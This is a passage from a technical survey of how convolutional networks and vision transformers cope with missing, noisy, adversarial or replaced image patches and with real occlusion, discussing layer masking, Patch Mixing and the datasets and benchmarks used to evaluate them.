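Jain and colleagues then retrained both networks with a random 50% of the patches missing from the training images, blacked out for ResNet-50 and dropped for ViT-S. They kept all other settings the same. The retrained ResNet-50 kept its predictions on masked images far more often than the original had. The retrained ViT-S behaved much like the original.

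The test measured how often predictions stayed the same, not accuracy, but the result still changes the meaning of the 0.1% figure. Half the patches of a photograph usually contain enough information for a ResNet-50 to classify it, and the architecture can learn to use them. The network in PatchDrop had never trained on images full of black squares, and its score reflects how badly it handled unfamiliar input. The figure is a fair warning to anyone who runs a standard ResNet-50 on images with blacked-out regions, but it is poor evidence that convolution cannot cope with missing content. Lee and colleagues reached a similar result with Patch Mixing, a training method that fills patches with pieces of other images. ConvNeXt trained this way beat the ordinary ConvNeXt at every level of random patch dropping.

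The ViTs in *PatchDropout* gained robustness from training on incomplete images, which somewhat qualifies Jain and colleagues' finding that retraining barely changes a ViT. *PatchDropout* measured accuracy, whereas Jain and colleagues counted unchanged predictions, so a modest gain could show up in one measure and not the other. In either case, a ViT needs the extra training much less than ResNet-50 does.

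### Layer masking: a CNN that skips the hole

Retraining produces a different network, which is a problem for anyone who wants to study the original. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for a way to run an already trained CNN on the visible part of an image alone. Their method, layer masking, passes a mask through the network together with the image. The mask holds a 1 at each visible position and a 0 at each missing one. Every convolution or pooling layer with a filter of width $k$ then works as follows:

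1. Set all the missing positions in the layer's input to zero.
2. Fill the missing positions next to the visible region with the average of their visible neighbours. A position whose visible neighbours are 4, 5 and 6 becomes 5. Repeat, moving inwards, until the filled band is $k$ positions wide. Balasubramanian and Feizi call this neighbour padding.
3. Apply the layer's filter as usual. At the border it now meets a smooth continuation of the picture and no artificial edge.
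4. Compute the mask for the next layer. An output position counts as visible if the filter's window contained at least one visible position.

In symbols, where $g_k$ is the original layer, $x$ its input and $m$ the mask, the new layer produces

$$\big(\,g_k(\text{Pad}_k(x,m)),\;\text{MaxPool}_k(m)\,\big)$$

The fourth step enlarges the visible region a little at each convolution. Without this step, the picture would lose its border at every layer and soon vanish. Where a skip connection adds two sets of values, the method keeps only the positions that are visible in both, which stops the holes from closing. Finally, the network averages its features over the image, and layer masking divides that average by the fraction of positions that are visible. If half the positions are missing, the plain average is about half its usual size, and dividing by 0.5 restores it.

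With this method, a ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy without retraining when up to half of an image's 16-pixel patches were missing. Balasubramanian and Feizi also averaged accuracy over all masking levels, from no patches removed to all of them, by computing the area under the accuracy curve. The table gives this average for random removal. Grey here means the average colour of ImageNet.

| Network | Black patches | Grey patches | Layer masking |
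|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.1% | 24.0% | 57.7% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 22.0% | 28.8% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50 with augmentation | 65.1% | 72.3% | 60.5% |
| MobileNet-v3 | 27.2% | 62.1% | 60.5% |
| EfficientNet | 25.2% | 66.1% | 56.1% |

Layer masking tripled the plain ResNet-50's average score, and much of the gain came from neighbour padding. Averaged over several ways of cutting up the images and several orders of removal, layer masking scored 56.0%, but only 45.0% when zeros replaced the padding, barely above the 44.0% for grey patches. The shape of the holes also mattered. With black patches, the plain ResNet-50 did worse when patches were removed at random (18.1%) than when the most salient ones were removed first (34.0%), even though removing salient patches first takes away more of the object. Salient patches tend to lie together, so removing them leaves one large hole rather than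 many scattered ones.

The networks in the last three rows were trained with grey substitutes for missing regions. Painting the patches grey worked better for them than layer masking. EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3 still did badly with black patches, so their robustness was largely limited to the grey used in training. The augmented ResNet-50 handled both colours well.

DeiT remained more robust than ResNet-50 even when the ResNet used layer masking. Part of DeiT's lead may again come from the augmentation used in its training, since Balasubramanian and Feizi found that DeiT also withstood masking better than plain ViTs trained without it.

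The outline of a mask can reveal what it hides, as when a black patch in the exact shape of a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. To test this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked the labelled object in each image, then swapped the mask's diagonally opposite quarters, which keeps its area but destroys its shape. Of the masking methods they compared, layer masking gave ResNet-50 the lowest average accuracy when the mask followed the object's outline and the highest when the mask was broken up, so the network relied least on the outline with this method. The mask's colour could also mislead the network, which often classified prairie grouse as black grouse when the bird was blacked out.

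### CNNs pre-trained on masked images

CNNs can also be trained on missing patches through masked image modelling, in which the network first learns to reconstruct hidden parts of unlabelled images and then trains on labelled ones. The method suits ViTs well because they can drop the hidden tokens. *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* (2022) interprets the method as teaching a network to produce the same features whichever patches are hidden. In that study, pre-training on even one image gave a better final network than training from scratch, which suggests that part of what the network learns concerns masking itself and not the content of the pictures.

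Tian and colleagues adapted the method to CNNs with sparse convolution, which computes an output only where the centre of the filter lies on a visible position. The holes therefore keep their shape through every layer. After pre-training, the same weights work as ordinary convolutions on whole images. ConvNeXt models pre-trained in this way, with 60% of each image hidden, classified intact images 0.7 to 2.7 points more accurately than comparable transformers pre-trained by masking.

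Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test with missing patches in *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling*. They used the PatchDrop code of Naseer and colleagues to test ResNet-50 and ViT-S on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They compared networks trained from scratch, with and without augmentations such as CutMix and random erasing, to networks that first had 400 rounds of masked pre-training. For ResNet-50, they filled the hidden patches with the average colour during pre-training.

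The augmentations and masked pre-training each made both networks considerably more robust to missing patches. Masked pre-training helped more than the augmentations, and more than contrastive pre-training, in which a network learns to match different views of the same image without filling in gaps. After the same treatment, ViT-S was still more robust to missing patches than ResNet-50, which Li and colleagues attribute to the greater flexibility of self-attention.

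This suggests that training with hidden patches fixes much of ResNet-50's weakness but does not fully close its gap to a ViT. However, ResNet-50 is an old design with small filters, and a ConvNeXt or RepLKNet might have closed more of the gap. On the full ImageNet, Li and colleagues compared a ViT-S after 400 rounds of pre-training with a ResNet-50 after only 100, so that comparison is less even.

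### Consequences for explanation methods

Missing patches matter beyond robustness tests, because several methods for explaining a network's predictions work by hiding parts of the image. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a common one. It creates many copies of an image with random regions switched off, records the network's score for the predicted class on each copy, and fits a simple linear formula:

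$$\text{score} \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the weight $w_i$ is the region's estimated importance. If the score falls because the masked copies look like crosswords, the weights partly reflect the masking pattern and not the importance of the regions.

Jain and colleagues tested LIME using 1,000 masked copies per image. They generated explanations with eight different fill colours and compared the regions ranked most important. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly more than random selections would. For a ViT with dropped tokens, they always agree because no fill colour is involved.

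They then removed the regions that an explanation ranked highest and counted how many predictions changed. A good explanation should change them quickly. They compared four explanations: the network's own, one from a copy of the same architecture with a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random ranking. For ResNet-50, all four changed predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not be used to distinguish real explanations from random ones. For ViT-S, the network's own explanation was clearly the best, the copy's came second, and the ResNet's and the random one had little effect. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half their patches missing also made the test work, but the explanations were then of the retrained network, not the original.

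Layer masking improves LIME's explanations without retraining the network. On 512 images, Balasubramanian and Feizi removed the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest and measured the plain ResNet-50's accuracy on what was left. Lower accuracy means a better explanation. Accuracy was 70.1% when LIME had used black patches, 60.9% with grey patches and 33.4% with layer masking. With layer masking, the important regions also matched the object's outline better, but this is weaker evidence because a network may rely on the background, as BagNet did when it recognised a tench by the angler's fingers.

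### Dropping tokens to find misleading cues

Reliance on the background is itself a defect that token dropping can help to find. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed one token at a time from a ViT-B/16 and recorded how much its confidence in the correct class fell. If $\hat{y}$ is the confidence with all 196 patch tokens and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ the confidence without token $k$, the influence of that token is $\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$. They then compared the most influential token outside the labelled box around the object with the most influential one inside it:

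$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k\,\text{outside}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k\,\text{inside}} \Delta_k}$$

A value above 1 means the strongest single piece of evidence lay outside the box. A second score, A-TSI, uses averages instead of maxima.

Kang and colleagues excluded images whose box filled nearly the whole picture and compared a ViT-B/16 trained on labels with two others, DINO and MAE. MAE is a masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct hidden patches. On the 26,317 images that all three models classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for the model trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE, so training to fill in hidden patches did not make a network concentrate on the object. Among the images with high scores, the researchers also found some in which the network relied on a watermark.

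Some high scores reflect useful context rather than misleading cues. For the model trained on labels, the "space bar" class had the highest average M-TSI, at 4.99. The box covers only that key, but the surrounding keyboard is good evidence that a space bar is present. Kang and colleagues note such cases, but they have not checked their scores against images with known misleading cues.

Removing one token at a time can also underestimate a patch's influence, because ViTs are robust to missing patches. When several patches carry the same evidence, losing any one of them changes little. For the model trained on labels, masking the most influential token lowered confidence by 0.06 on average, and masking the top 20 lowered it by 0.20. A misleading cue that covers many patches could therefore receive a low score.

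Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three ViTs to classify breast masses in mammograms. In the images with high scores, influential tokens lay outside the breast, for instance on fatty tissue of the chest. These were selected examples, so they show that the method can expose such errors but not how often the ViTs make them.

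## Filling patches with noise or pieces of other images

Blacked-out patches and deleted tokens contain nothing that a classifier could mistake for part of an object. In real photographs, the things that cover objects have edges, colours and textures that can mislead it. Several groups have therefore repeated the patch experiments, filling the gaps with noisy or blurred versions of the original patches, pure random noise, or squares cut from other photographs. The results depend heavily on the filling. Transformers cope well with some kinds and fail on others, and they outperform convolutional networks with only some of them.

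### Damaged patches and adversarial patches

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50 and the smaller DeiT-T with ResNet-18. The networks in each pair are similar in size and in accuracy on intact images. Both ResNets were trained with DeiT's recipe, so CutMix and random erasing, which confounded the PatchDrop comparison, cannot explain a difference here.

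The researchers damaged patches in two ways. For natural corruption, they randomly picked some of the image's 196 patches, each covering about 0.5% of the image, and applied one of 15 common corruptions, such as noise or blur, at the highest severity. For an adversarial attack, they replaced a patch with random pixels, then adjusted those pixels in up to 10,000 small steps, each chosen to lower the network's probability for the correct class. The attack requires full access to the network's weights.

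Their measure is the fooling rate, which is the share of images that a network gets wrong after the damage, counting only images that both networks classify correctly when intact. A lower rate is better.

| Network | 32 corrupted patches | 96 corrupted | All 196 corrupted | 1 adversarial patch | 2 adversarial | 4 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 18.2% | 49.8% | 30.6% | 59.3% | 87.2% |
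| DeiT-S | 1.8% | 7.4% | 38.9% | 61.5% | 95.4% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.8% | 31.6% | 61.3% | 39.4% | 73.8% | 96.1% |
| DeiT-T | 6.4% | 14.6% | 55.9% | 63.3% | 95.8% | 100% |

With about half of the patches corrupted, ResNet-50 made two and a half times as many errors as DeiT-S. When every patch was corrupted, the ratio fell to 1.3. This drop would be expected if the transformer's advantage came from relying on clean patches, since none remained. DeiT-S was more vulnerable to adversarial patches. One such patch misled it on 61.5% of images, compared with 30.6% for ResNet-50, and two misled it on almost every image.

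Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. Their attention maps show DeiT giving little weight to corrupted patches, even ones that cover the main object, while ResNet's feature maps hardly change. An attacker can push the same mechanism the other way. Suppose that the attacked token's raw score is 8 higher than the scores of the other 196 tokens, which are all equal. Softmax then gives it a weight of

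$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+196} \approx 94\%,$$

so one patch supplies nearly the whole of the new token. The remedy they propose is to divide all the scores by a temperature $T$ slightly above 1 before the softmax. With $T = 1.2$, the weight in this example drops to about 80%. In their tests, temperatures up to 1.3 made DeiT harder to fool and rarely reduced its accuracy on clean images.

Results from other architectures support this account. Mixer, which cuts images into patches as a ViT does but has no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, about the same as ResNet's. Swin, which uses windowed attention, was as robust as the CNNs. Gu and colleagues suspect that a single patch cannot dominate the attention when it interacts with a limited and changing set of neighbours. Vulnerability to adversarial patches is therefore a property of DeiT-style global attention, and one cannot assume that every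 transformer shares it.

The attack also depended on the patch grid. A finished adversarial patch fooled DeiT-T on only about 2.5% of images when moved by one pixel, but on 29% when moved by exactly 16 pixels, so that it filled the neighbouring patch. An attack on a randomly placed square that straddled several patches fooled DeiT-S on 47.9% of images, compared with 61.5% for a square aligned with the grid. DeiT was still the more vulnerable network, but part of its weakness in the table comes from aligning the attack with its input patches. Attacks on ResNet-18 worked best near the centre of the image, even when the object was in a corner, which is consistent with the small influence of pixels near the edge in a CNN. DeiT-T was about equally vulnerable everywhere.

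*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compared DeiT-S and ResNet-50 at nearly identical accuracy (76.8% and 76.9%). It found that a CNN trained with a transformer's recipe resisted adversarial attacks, including attacks confined to patches, about as well as a transformer. Gu and colleagues reached a different result but also trained both networks with one recipe, so training alone does not explain the disagreement. The design of the attacks may explain it, since Gu and colleagues optimised a square that coincided with one DeiT token.

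### Noise on a patch and noise in place of a patch

Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, separated two operations that are easy to confuse. One adds noise to a patch, which leaves the original content partly visible. The other discards the patch and puts random noise in its place:

$$\hat{x} = M \odot x + (1-M)\odot\delta$$

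Here $x$ is the image, $\delta$ is random noise, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask $M$ is 1 on the patches to keep and 0 on the others.

They illustrated the difference with RVT-Ti, a small transformer designed for robustness. Its confidence in the correct class of one example image was 63.8% before they altered a random 10% of the patches. Adding noise to those patches at the highest severity lowered the confidence by 2.5 points, while replacing them with noise lowered it to 17.3% and changing them adversarially lowered it to 3.1%. Their explanation is that a patch with added noise still contains plenty of information, which the network can relate to the neighbouring patches.

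The average effect was milder than on that single image. Over the ImageNet validation images, with many random choices of which 10% of patches to replace with noise, RVT-Ti's accuracy ranged from roughly 60% to 75%, compared with 79.2% on intact images. That is still a large loss for a tenth of the patches. DeiT-S lost only about ten points when Naseer and colleagues blacked out half the patches. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but Guo and colleagues also report that noise is a harder test than dropping patches. One plausible reason is that every black patch gives the same vector before the position embedding is added, and a network can learn to discount that vector, whereas each noise patch gives a new one.

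Replacing patches with noise also disturbed attention far from those patches. In one example, the average cosine similarity between RVT-Ti's attention maps for the clean and noisy images was only 0.43. This limits the explanation from Gu and colleagues, because attention gives little weight to a blurred or grainy patch but does not reliably do so for a patch with foreign content.

The remedy in this study is a training method called RSPC, for reducing sensitivity to patch corruptions. A small auxiliary network $C$ chooses 10% of each training image's patches, and the method overwrites them with noise. The classifier $F$ then processes both the clean image and the damaged one, and a penalty measures how far apart its features are, averaged over its $L$ attention blocks:

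$$\min_F \max_C \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}(x) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(x,\hat{x})\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert F_l(x)-F_l(\hat{x})\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image, and $\lambda$ is 0.005. The auxiliary network learns to pick the patches that disturb the features most, often an animal's eyes or face, while the classifier learns to keep its features stable without them.

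The gains were consistent but modest. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose from 14.6% to 16.5% for RVT-Ti and from 28.5% to 32.1% for the larger RVT-B. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points. On ImageNet-C, Guo and colleagues measured mean corruption error, for which lower is better. The error of FAN-B-Hybrid, another robust transformer, was 46.1 without the method, 45.6 when the method chose patches at random and 44.5 when the auxiliary network chose them, so most of the benefit came from hiding the patches the network relied on most.

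### Swin against ConvNeXt

Noise is still an artificial filling. Lee and colleagues made a similar objection to PatchDrop, because real occluders are usually other objects with their own shapes and textures. They asked whether transformers can ignore "out-of-context" patches, meaning squares from an unrelated picture, and called this ability patch selectivity. Their first hypothesis was that attention makes it easier to discount such patches, whereas a convolution mixes them with whatever is next to them.

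They tested this on Swin and ConvNeXt. Both Tiny versions have 28 million parameters and need 4.5 billion operations per image, according to Ruiz and colleagues, and both Small versions have 50 million and need 8.7 billion. ConvNeXt-T is 0.9 points more accurate than Swin-T on ImageNet, and the Small versions are within 0.1 points of each other.

In an earlier study, *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) compared two transformers, Swin and ViT, with two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and the ResNet-like BiT. They tested several kinds of robustness and found no clear winner. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the networks on images that paired a handwritten digit with a small colour photograph, either of which was enough to give the answer. Nearly all the networks, including transformers, learned to use only the digit, which was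 the easier cue. Scrambling the photographs left accuracy near 100%, while scrambling the digits reduced it to about 50%, which is chance for two classes. ConvNeXt-B also depended slightly less on backgrounds than Swin-B did. The study did not test missing or replaced patches, where Lee and colleagues say they found an "incontrovertible difference".

In one test, researchers replaced a growing share of the squares in ImageNet validation images with squares from other images, using 7 by 7 and 14 by 14 grids, and scored each answer against the original label. ConvNeXt's accuracy fell much faster than Swin's, and the gap widened as they replaced more squares.

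If two randomly paired images each supply half of the patches, nothing in the composite shows which one was the original. A network can only guess which image's class is correct, so over many pairs no network, whatever its architecture, can score much above 50%. The comparison is most informative when fewer patches are replaced and the original image clearly dominates.

Swin had already withstood blank squares better than ConvNeXt among the Base versions that Malik and colleagues tested. The gap was wider for the Tiny versions. With half of each image black in 8-pixel squares, Swin-T kept 85.4% accuracy and ConvNeXt-T 23.9%. It is less clear whether this holds for transformers and CNNs in general. RepLKNet, a CNN with filters up to 31 pixels wide, did noticeably better than ViT when Chen and colleagues blacked out the salient patches, so a CNN with wide enough filters does not share ConvNeXt's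 weakness.

### How Patch Mixing works

Lee and colleagues then tried to train the missing ability into ConvNeXt. Patch Mixing builds each training example from two images, $x_A$ and $x_B$, with labels $y_A$ and $y_B$:

1. Divide the image into $N$ equal squares. Lee and colleagues used a 7 by 7 grid, so $N = 49$, and each square of a 224-pixel image is 32 pixels wide.
2. Draw a replacement share $r$ at random for each batch of images, from a beta distribution, and choose $N_1 = rN$ squares at random.
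3. Fill those squares with the squares at the same positions in $x_B$. With a mask $M$ that is 1 on the chosen squares and 0 elsewhere,

$$\tilde{x} = (1-M)\odot x_A + M\odot x_B.$$

4. Mix the labels in the same proportion, $\tilde{y} = (1-r)\,y_A + r\,y_B$, and apply label smoothing, which moves a little of the probability from these two classes to all the others.

CutMix uses the same labeling rule but pastes a single rectangle. Patch Mixing scatters squares from one image across the other, which creates many more borders between the two and leaves fewer positions where a CNN's filter covers only one image.

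Cascante-Bonilla, Sekhon and colleagues had already proposed PatchMix in *Evolving Image Compositions for Feature Representation Learning* (2021), with extra losses on individual patches and an evolutionary search for good image pairs and mixing patterns. It raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.16 points over a base model. They used a 4 by 4 grid on older CNNs, while Lee and colleagues found that a finer grid worked better for modern CNNs. Lee and colleagues also skipped the search, since random mixing took less compute and was sufficient for their purpose.

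They trained the networks from scratch with the original scripts, adding Patch Mixing and removing random erasing. Using both together removed too much information from the images and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. Each time the script mixed images, it used Patch Mixing, CutMix or Mixup with equal probability. (Mixup blends two whole images, so that one shows faintly through the other.) The ordinary Swin and ConvNeXt also trained on images containing pieces of other images, since their recipes already include CutMix. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of adding scattered squares and removing random erasing.

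### Level on inserted patches

ConvNeXt trained with Patch Mixing performed as well as the original Swin on images with inserted squares, while Swin gained little on average from the same training. Lee and colleagues conclude that Patch Mixing gives CNNs an ability that transformers already have. Jain and colleagues got a result similar to ConvNeXt's when they retrained ResNet-50 on half-blank images.

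Some of the gain arises because the test on inserted squares uses almost the same operation as the training. But Patch Mixing also helped with other changes to the image. When patches were blacked out on a 7 by 7 grid, the retrained ConvNeXt beat the original Swin at both sizes, although its training images contained no black squares.

Training with Patch Mixing also helped ConvNeXt on shuffled images. Lee and colleagues cut the validation images into as many as 196 pieces and rearranged them at random. The retrained ConvNeXt's lead over the ordinary one grew with the number of pieces, to more than 20 points. ConvNeXt-S then almost equalled the original Swin-S, and ConvNeXt-T came close to Swin-T. Patch Mixing never moves a square from its place, so the networks had not been trained on shuffled images either. They had probably learned to use individual squares without continuous surroundings,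 which works equally well when the neighbouring squares are wrong.

Shuffling was the only test in which Patch Mixing consistently improved Swin too. This fits poorly with the idea that the method only gives CNNs what transformers already have. Lee and colleagues describe insensitivity to patch order as built into transformers, but the algebraic argument for this does not apply to Swin.

### A selectivity score with tiny differences

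To look for the cause inside the networks, Lee and colleagues measured which parts of a mixed image affect the prediction. They began with RISE, which, like LIME, records the network's score under many random masks. It gives high importance to the pixels that were visible when the score was high. The occluding patch may itself show an ImageNet class, and ordinary RISE can highlight it as general evidence. Their variant, c-RISE, therefore subtracts the score from a copy of the classifier whose final weights have the opposite sign:

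$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[B]\,N_B}\sum_{i=1}^{N_B}\big[f(x\odot B_i)-f'(x\odot B_i)\big]\,B_i(\lambda)$$

In this formula $B_i$ is one of the $N_B$ random masks, $f$ is the classifier, $f'$ is the copy and $\lambda$ is a pixel. Summing the importance of the pixels from the original picture measures patch selectivity. The published scores instead give the importance of the inserted patches, so lower is better.

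| Network | Inserted patches on a 7 by 7 grid | On a 14 by 14 grid |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.0201 | 0.0198 |
| ConvNeXt-T with Patch Mixing | 0.0194 | 0.0196 |
| Swin-T | 0.0196 | 0.0197 |
| Swin-T with Patch Mixing | 0.0197 | 0.0198 |

The scores follow the order the hypothesis predicts, but the differences are tiny. On the 7 by 7 grid, Swin-T's score is 2.5% lower than ConvNeXt-T's. On the 14 by 14 grid, the two differ by one unit in the last decimal place, and Swin-T with Patch Mixing has the same score as the ordinary ConvNeXt-T. The scores come from 500 images, five from each of 100 classes, and have no error bars. In a plot of 20 of those classes, Patch Mixing improved ConvNeXt's score in 17, so the direction of the effect may be real. But such small changes could hardly explain the large differences in accuracy on mixed images.

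Another weakness is that RISE blacks out the hidden pixels, so the missingness bias that distorted LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 could also affect these maps. Accuracy on the mixed images is stronger evidence of whether Swin ignores foreign patches better.

### From foreign patches to foreign objects

Lee and colleagues' second hypothesis was that a network with better patch selectivity also does better when real objects hide one another. They tested it on three sets of images.

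The Superimposed Masked Dataset (SMD) is the ImageNet validation set with objects pasted on top. The researchers cut out two examples each of 14 kinds of object that are not ImageNet classes, including drones, skateboards, popcorn and bacteria. They pasted several rotated copies of one object onto each photograph until the copies covered about 10%, 20% or 30% of it.

The full version of the Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset (NVD), from Ruiz and colleagues, has 272,000 computer-generated images of 92 object models in a kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting. In the occlusion part, a stone bookend, a red die or a green L-shaped block moves from left to right between the camera and the object.

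The Realistic Occlusion Dataset (ROD) contains real photographs of just over 40 objects from 16 classes, including a banana, a hammer and a laptop. Each object sits on a table, and a red or blue block of wood or piece of cardboard covers part of it in 12 different positions. One more photograph shows the object uncovered.

The table gives top-1 accuracy for ImageNet and SMD and top-5 accuracy for NVD and ROD.

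| Network | ImageNet | SMD | NVD | ROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 40.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T with Patch Mixing | 82.1% | 48.9% | 26.1% | 42.6% |
| Swin-T | 81.2% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 41.9% |
| Swin-T with Patch Mixing | 81.3% | 57.2% | 18.9% | 40.2% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.1% | 49.4% | 21.9% | 48.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S with Patch Mixing | 83.2% | 50.1% | 25.8% | 48.4% |
| Swin-S | 83.2% | 60.4% | 20.5% | 44.3% |
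| Swin-S with Patch Mixing | 82.9% | 60.2% | 18.2% | 48.2% |

SMD clearly supports the claim about Swin. Swin-T leads ConvNeXt-T by 8.9 points there, despite its lower accuracy on intact images, and Swin-S leads ConvNeXt-S by 11. Swin-T's lead grows from 4.8 points at 10% coverage to 10.4 at 20% and 11.3 at 30%.

Pasted objects also reduce accuracy far more than black squares do. With a tenth of the image covered, ConvNeXt-T's accuracy fell 19 points, from 82.1% to 63.2%. In Malik and colleagues' test, which used easier images, it lost less than one point when a tenth of the squares were blacked out. Accuracy also does not depend on the covered area alone, since ConvNeXt-T scored 41.1% at 20% coverage and only slightly less, 38.6%, at 30%.

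Patch Mixing brought ConvNeXt level with Swin on inserted squares, but on the pasted objects in SMD it closed only 1.3 of the 8.9 points between the Tiny networks and 0.7 of the 11 between the Small ones. If patch selectivity explained robustness to occlusion, Patch Mixing should have closed most of both gaps. Either ConvNeXt's gain is specific to square fragments, or Swin's lead on SMD has another cause.

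On NVD, the order is reversed: ConvNeXt-T is 7 points ahead of Swin-T and ConvNeXt-S 1.4 points ahead of Swin-S. These scores mix two abilities, though. A network trained on photographs must first recognise a computer-generated object at all, and ConvNeXt is better at that. Across the whole of NVD, most of which has no occluder, Ruiz and colleagues found top-1 accuracies of 24.7% for ConvNeXt-T and 21.1% for Swin-T. To remove this effect, they considered only objects that a network recognised in the unobstructed scene and counted how many it still recognised with the occluder at position $\theta$:

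$$C(\theta) = \frac{\text{recognised without the occluder and with it at }\theta}{\text{recognised without the occluder}}$$

By this measure, Swin was slightly ahead for many occluder positions, and it was ahead at every network size when the occluder was directly in front of the object. The NVD column is therefore poor evidence against Swin's resistance to occlusion, but it does show that a network with such resistance may still not be the better classifier of occluded images.

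Results on the same measure complicate the finding that Patch Mixing leaves transformers unharmed. When Lee and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to their own networks, Swin with Patch Mixing did much worse than the original Swin wherever the occluder was placed. ConvNeXt improved with Patch Mixing and did better than the original Swin under lighter occlusion, but ConvNeXt-T with Patch Mixing fell behind Swin-T again as the occluder neared the centre.

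Neither family is consistently better on the ROD photographs. Swin-T is 1.5 points ahead of ConvNeXt-T, but ConvNeXt-S is 4.1 points ahead of Swin-S. Patch Mixing raised ConvNeXt-T by 2.2 points and Swin-S by 3.9, lowered Swin-T by 1.7, and left ConvNeXt-S unchanged. ROD has so few objects that each accounts for more than 2% of the photographs. Recognising one or two more objects when they are covered from most angles can therefore produce any of these differences.

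Swin therefore has a clear advantage when researchers paste squares or cut-outs into finished photographs, but the advantage shrinks or disappears when the occluder is a solid object in the scene. Similarly, Patch Mixing helps ConvNeXt a lot on scattered squares, but its benefit is small or uneven elsewhere. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024), a later benchmark of partly hidden objects, also found that the related methods Mixup and CutMix had mixed and minimal effects.

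## Objects hidden by other objects

Results on blanked or replaced patches are a useful guide to real occlusion if the networks rank in the same order when real objects block the view, or lose about as much accuracy. Researchers have checked this with video frames, simulated scenes and artificial obstacles, and several groups also tested human viewers.

### Crops from video

*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO). Its images come from OVIS, a video collection with a box around each object and a grade for how much of the object is hidden. Cropping the boxes gave about 88,000 images in 23 classes, such as cat, tiger, parrot and zebra. The images are divided into three levels, with the object unoccluded, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden.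 No object appears in both the training and the test images.

The researchers started every network from ImageNet weights and fine-tuned it only on unoccluded crops from IRUO. The 14 set-ups cover three CNN designs (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50, a ResNet with parallel branches in each block), three transformers (ViT, DeiT and Swin), and CompositionalNet, which models object parts and occluders explicitly. Some of these were also trained with Mixup, CutMix or a similar augmentation. Swin was the most accurate at every occlusion level and DeiT came second. CompositionalNet came last, although it had beaten ordinary CNNs in earlier work on vehicles.

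Two properties of the data limit what these scores can show. The 26,400 test crops come from only about a thousand objects, and frames from one video look alike. The labels also do not distinguish objects hidden by another class from objects hidden by their own class, so a network that responds only to the front zebra of two will still label the hidden one correctly.

For the comparison with people, Kassaw and colleagues chose 552 crops, eight per class at each level, leaving out small and blurry ones. Twenty people each labelled 200 crops by answering a series of narrowing questions, such as whether the picture showed an animal. About seven people saw each crop. The researchers then dropped two participants who did much worse than others who saw the same crops.

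### One loss, measured four ways

The table uses the 552-image subset to compare unoccluded crops with crops of objects that are more than half hidden. The last three columns are calculated from the first two.

| | Unoccluded | More than half hidden | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 58.7% | 17.4 | 22.9% | 1.7 |
| ViT-B | 67.4% | 61.4% | 6.0 | 8.9% | 1.2 |
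| DeiT-B | 84.2% | 72.3% | 11.9 | 14.1% | 1.8 |
| Swin-B | 91.8% | 74.4% | 17.4 | 19.0% | 3.1 |
| People | 94.7% | 80.0% | 14.7 | 15.5% | 3.8 |

ViT-B looks the most robust when measured by points of accuracy lost, and Swin-B and ResNet-50 tie for last. Swin-B loses a smaller share of its original accuracy than ResNet-50 does. People come last when measured by growth in errors, because they made so few errors on unoccluded crops that any increase is proportionally large. People have the highest accuracy on occluded objects, followed by Swin-B, DeiT-B, ViT-B and ResNet-50. This last ranking matters most to someone choosing a network for occluded scenes, but it combines the ability to handle occlusion with the ability to recognise objects in general.

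Each level has only 184 images, so the sampling error is large. If $p_0$ and $p_2$ are the accuracies at the two levels, the standard error of the loss is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_2(1-p_2)}{184}}$$

For ResNet-50 the standard error is 4.8 points, so the 95% range for its loss is about 8 to 27 points. For ViT-B the range is from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 16. The two losses differ by 11.4 points, or about 1.6 standard errors if they are treated as independent, which is weak evidence that ViT-B is more robust. The two levels also contain different photographs, so each loss includes any difference in how hard the photographs are.

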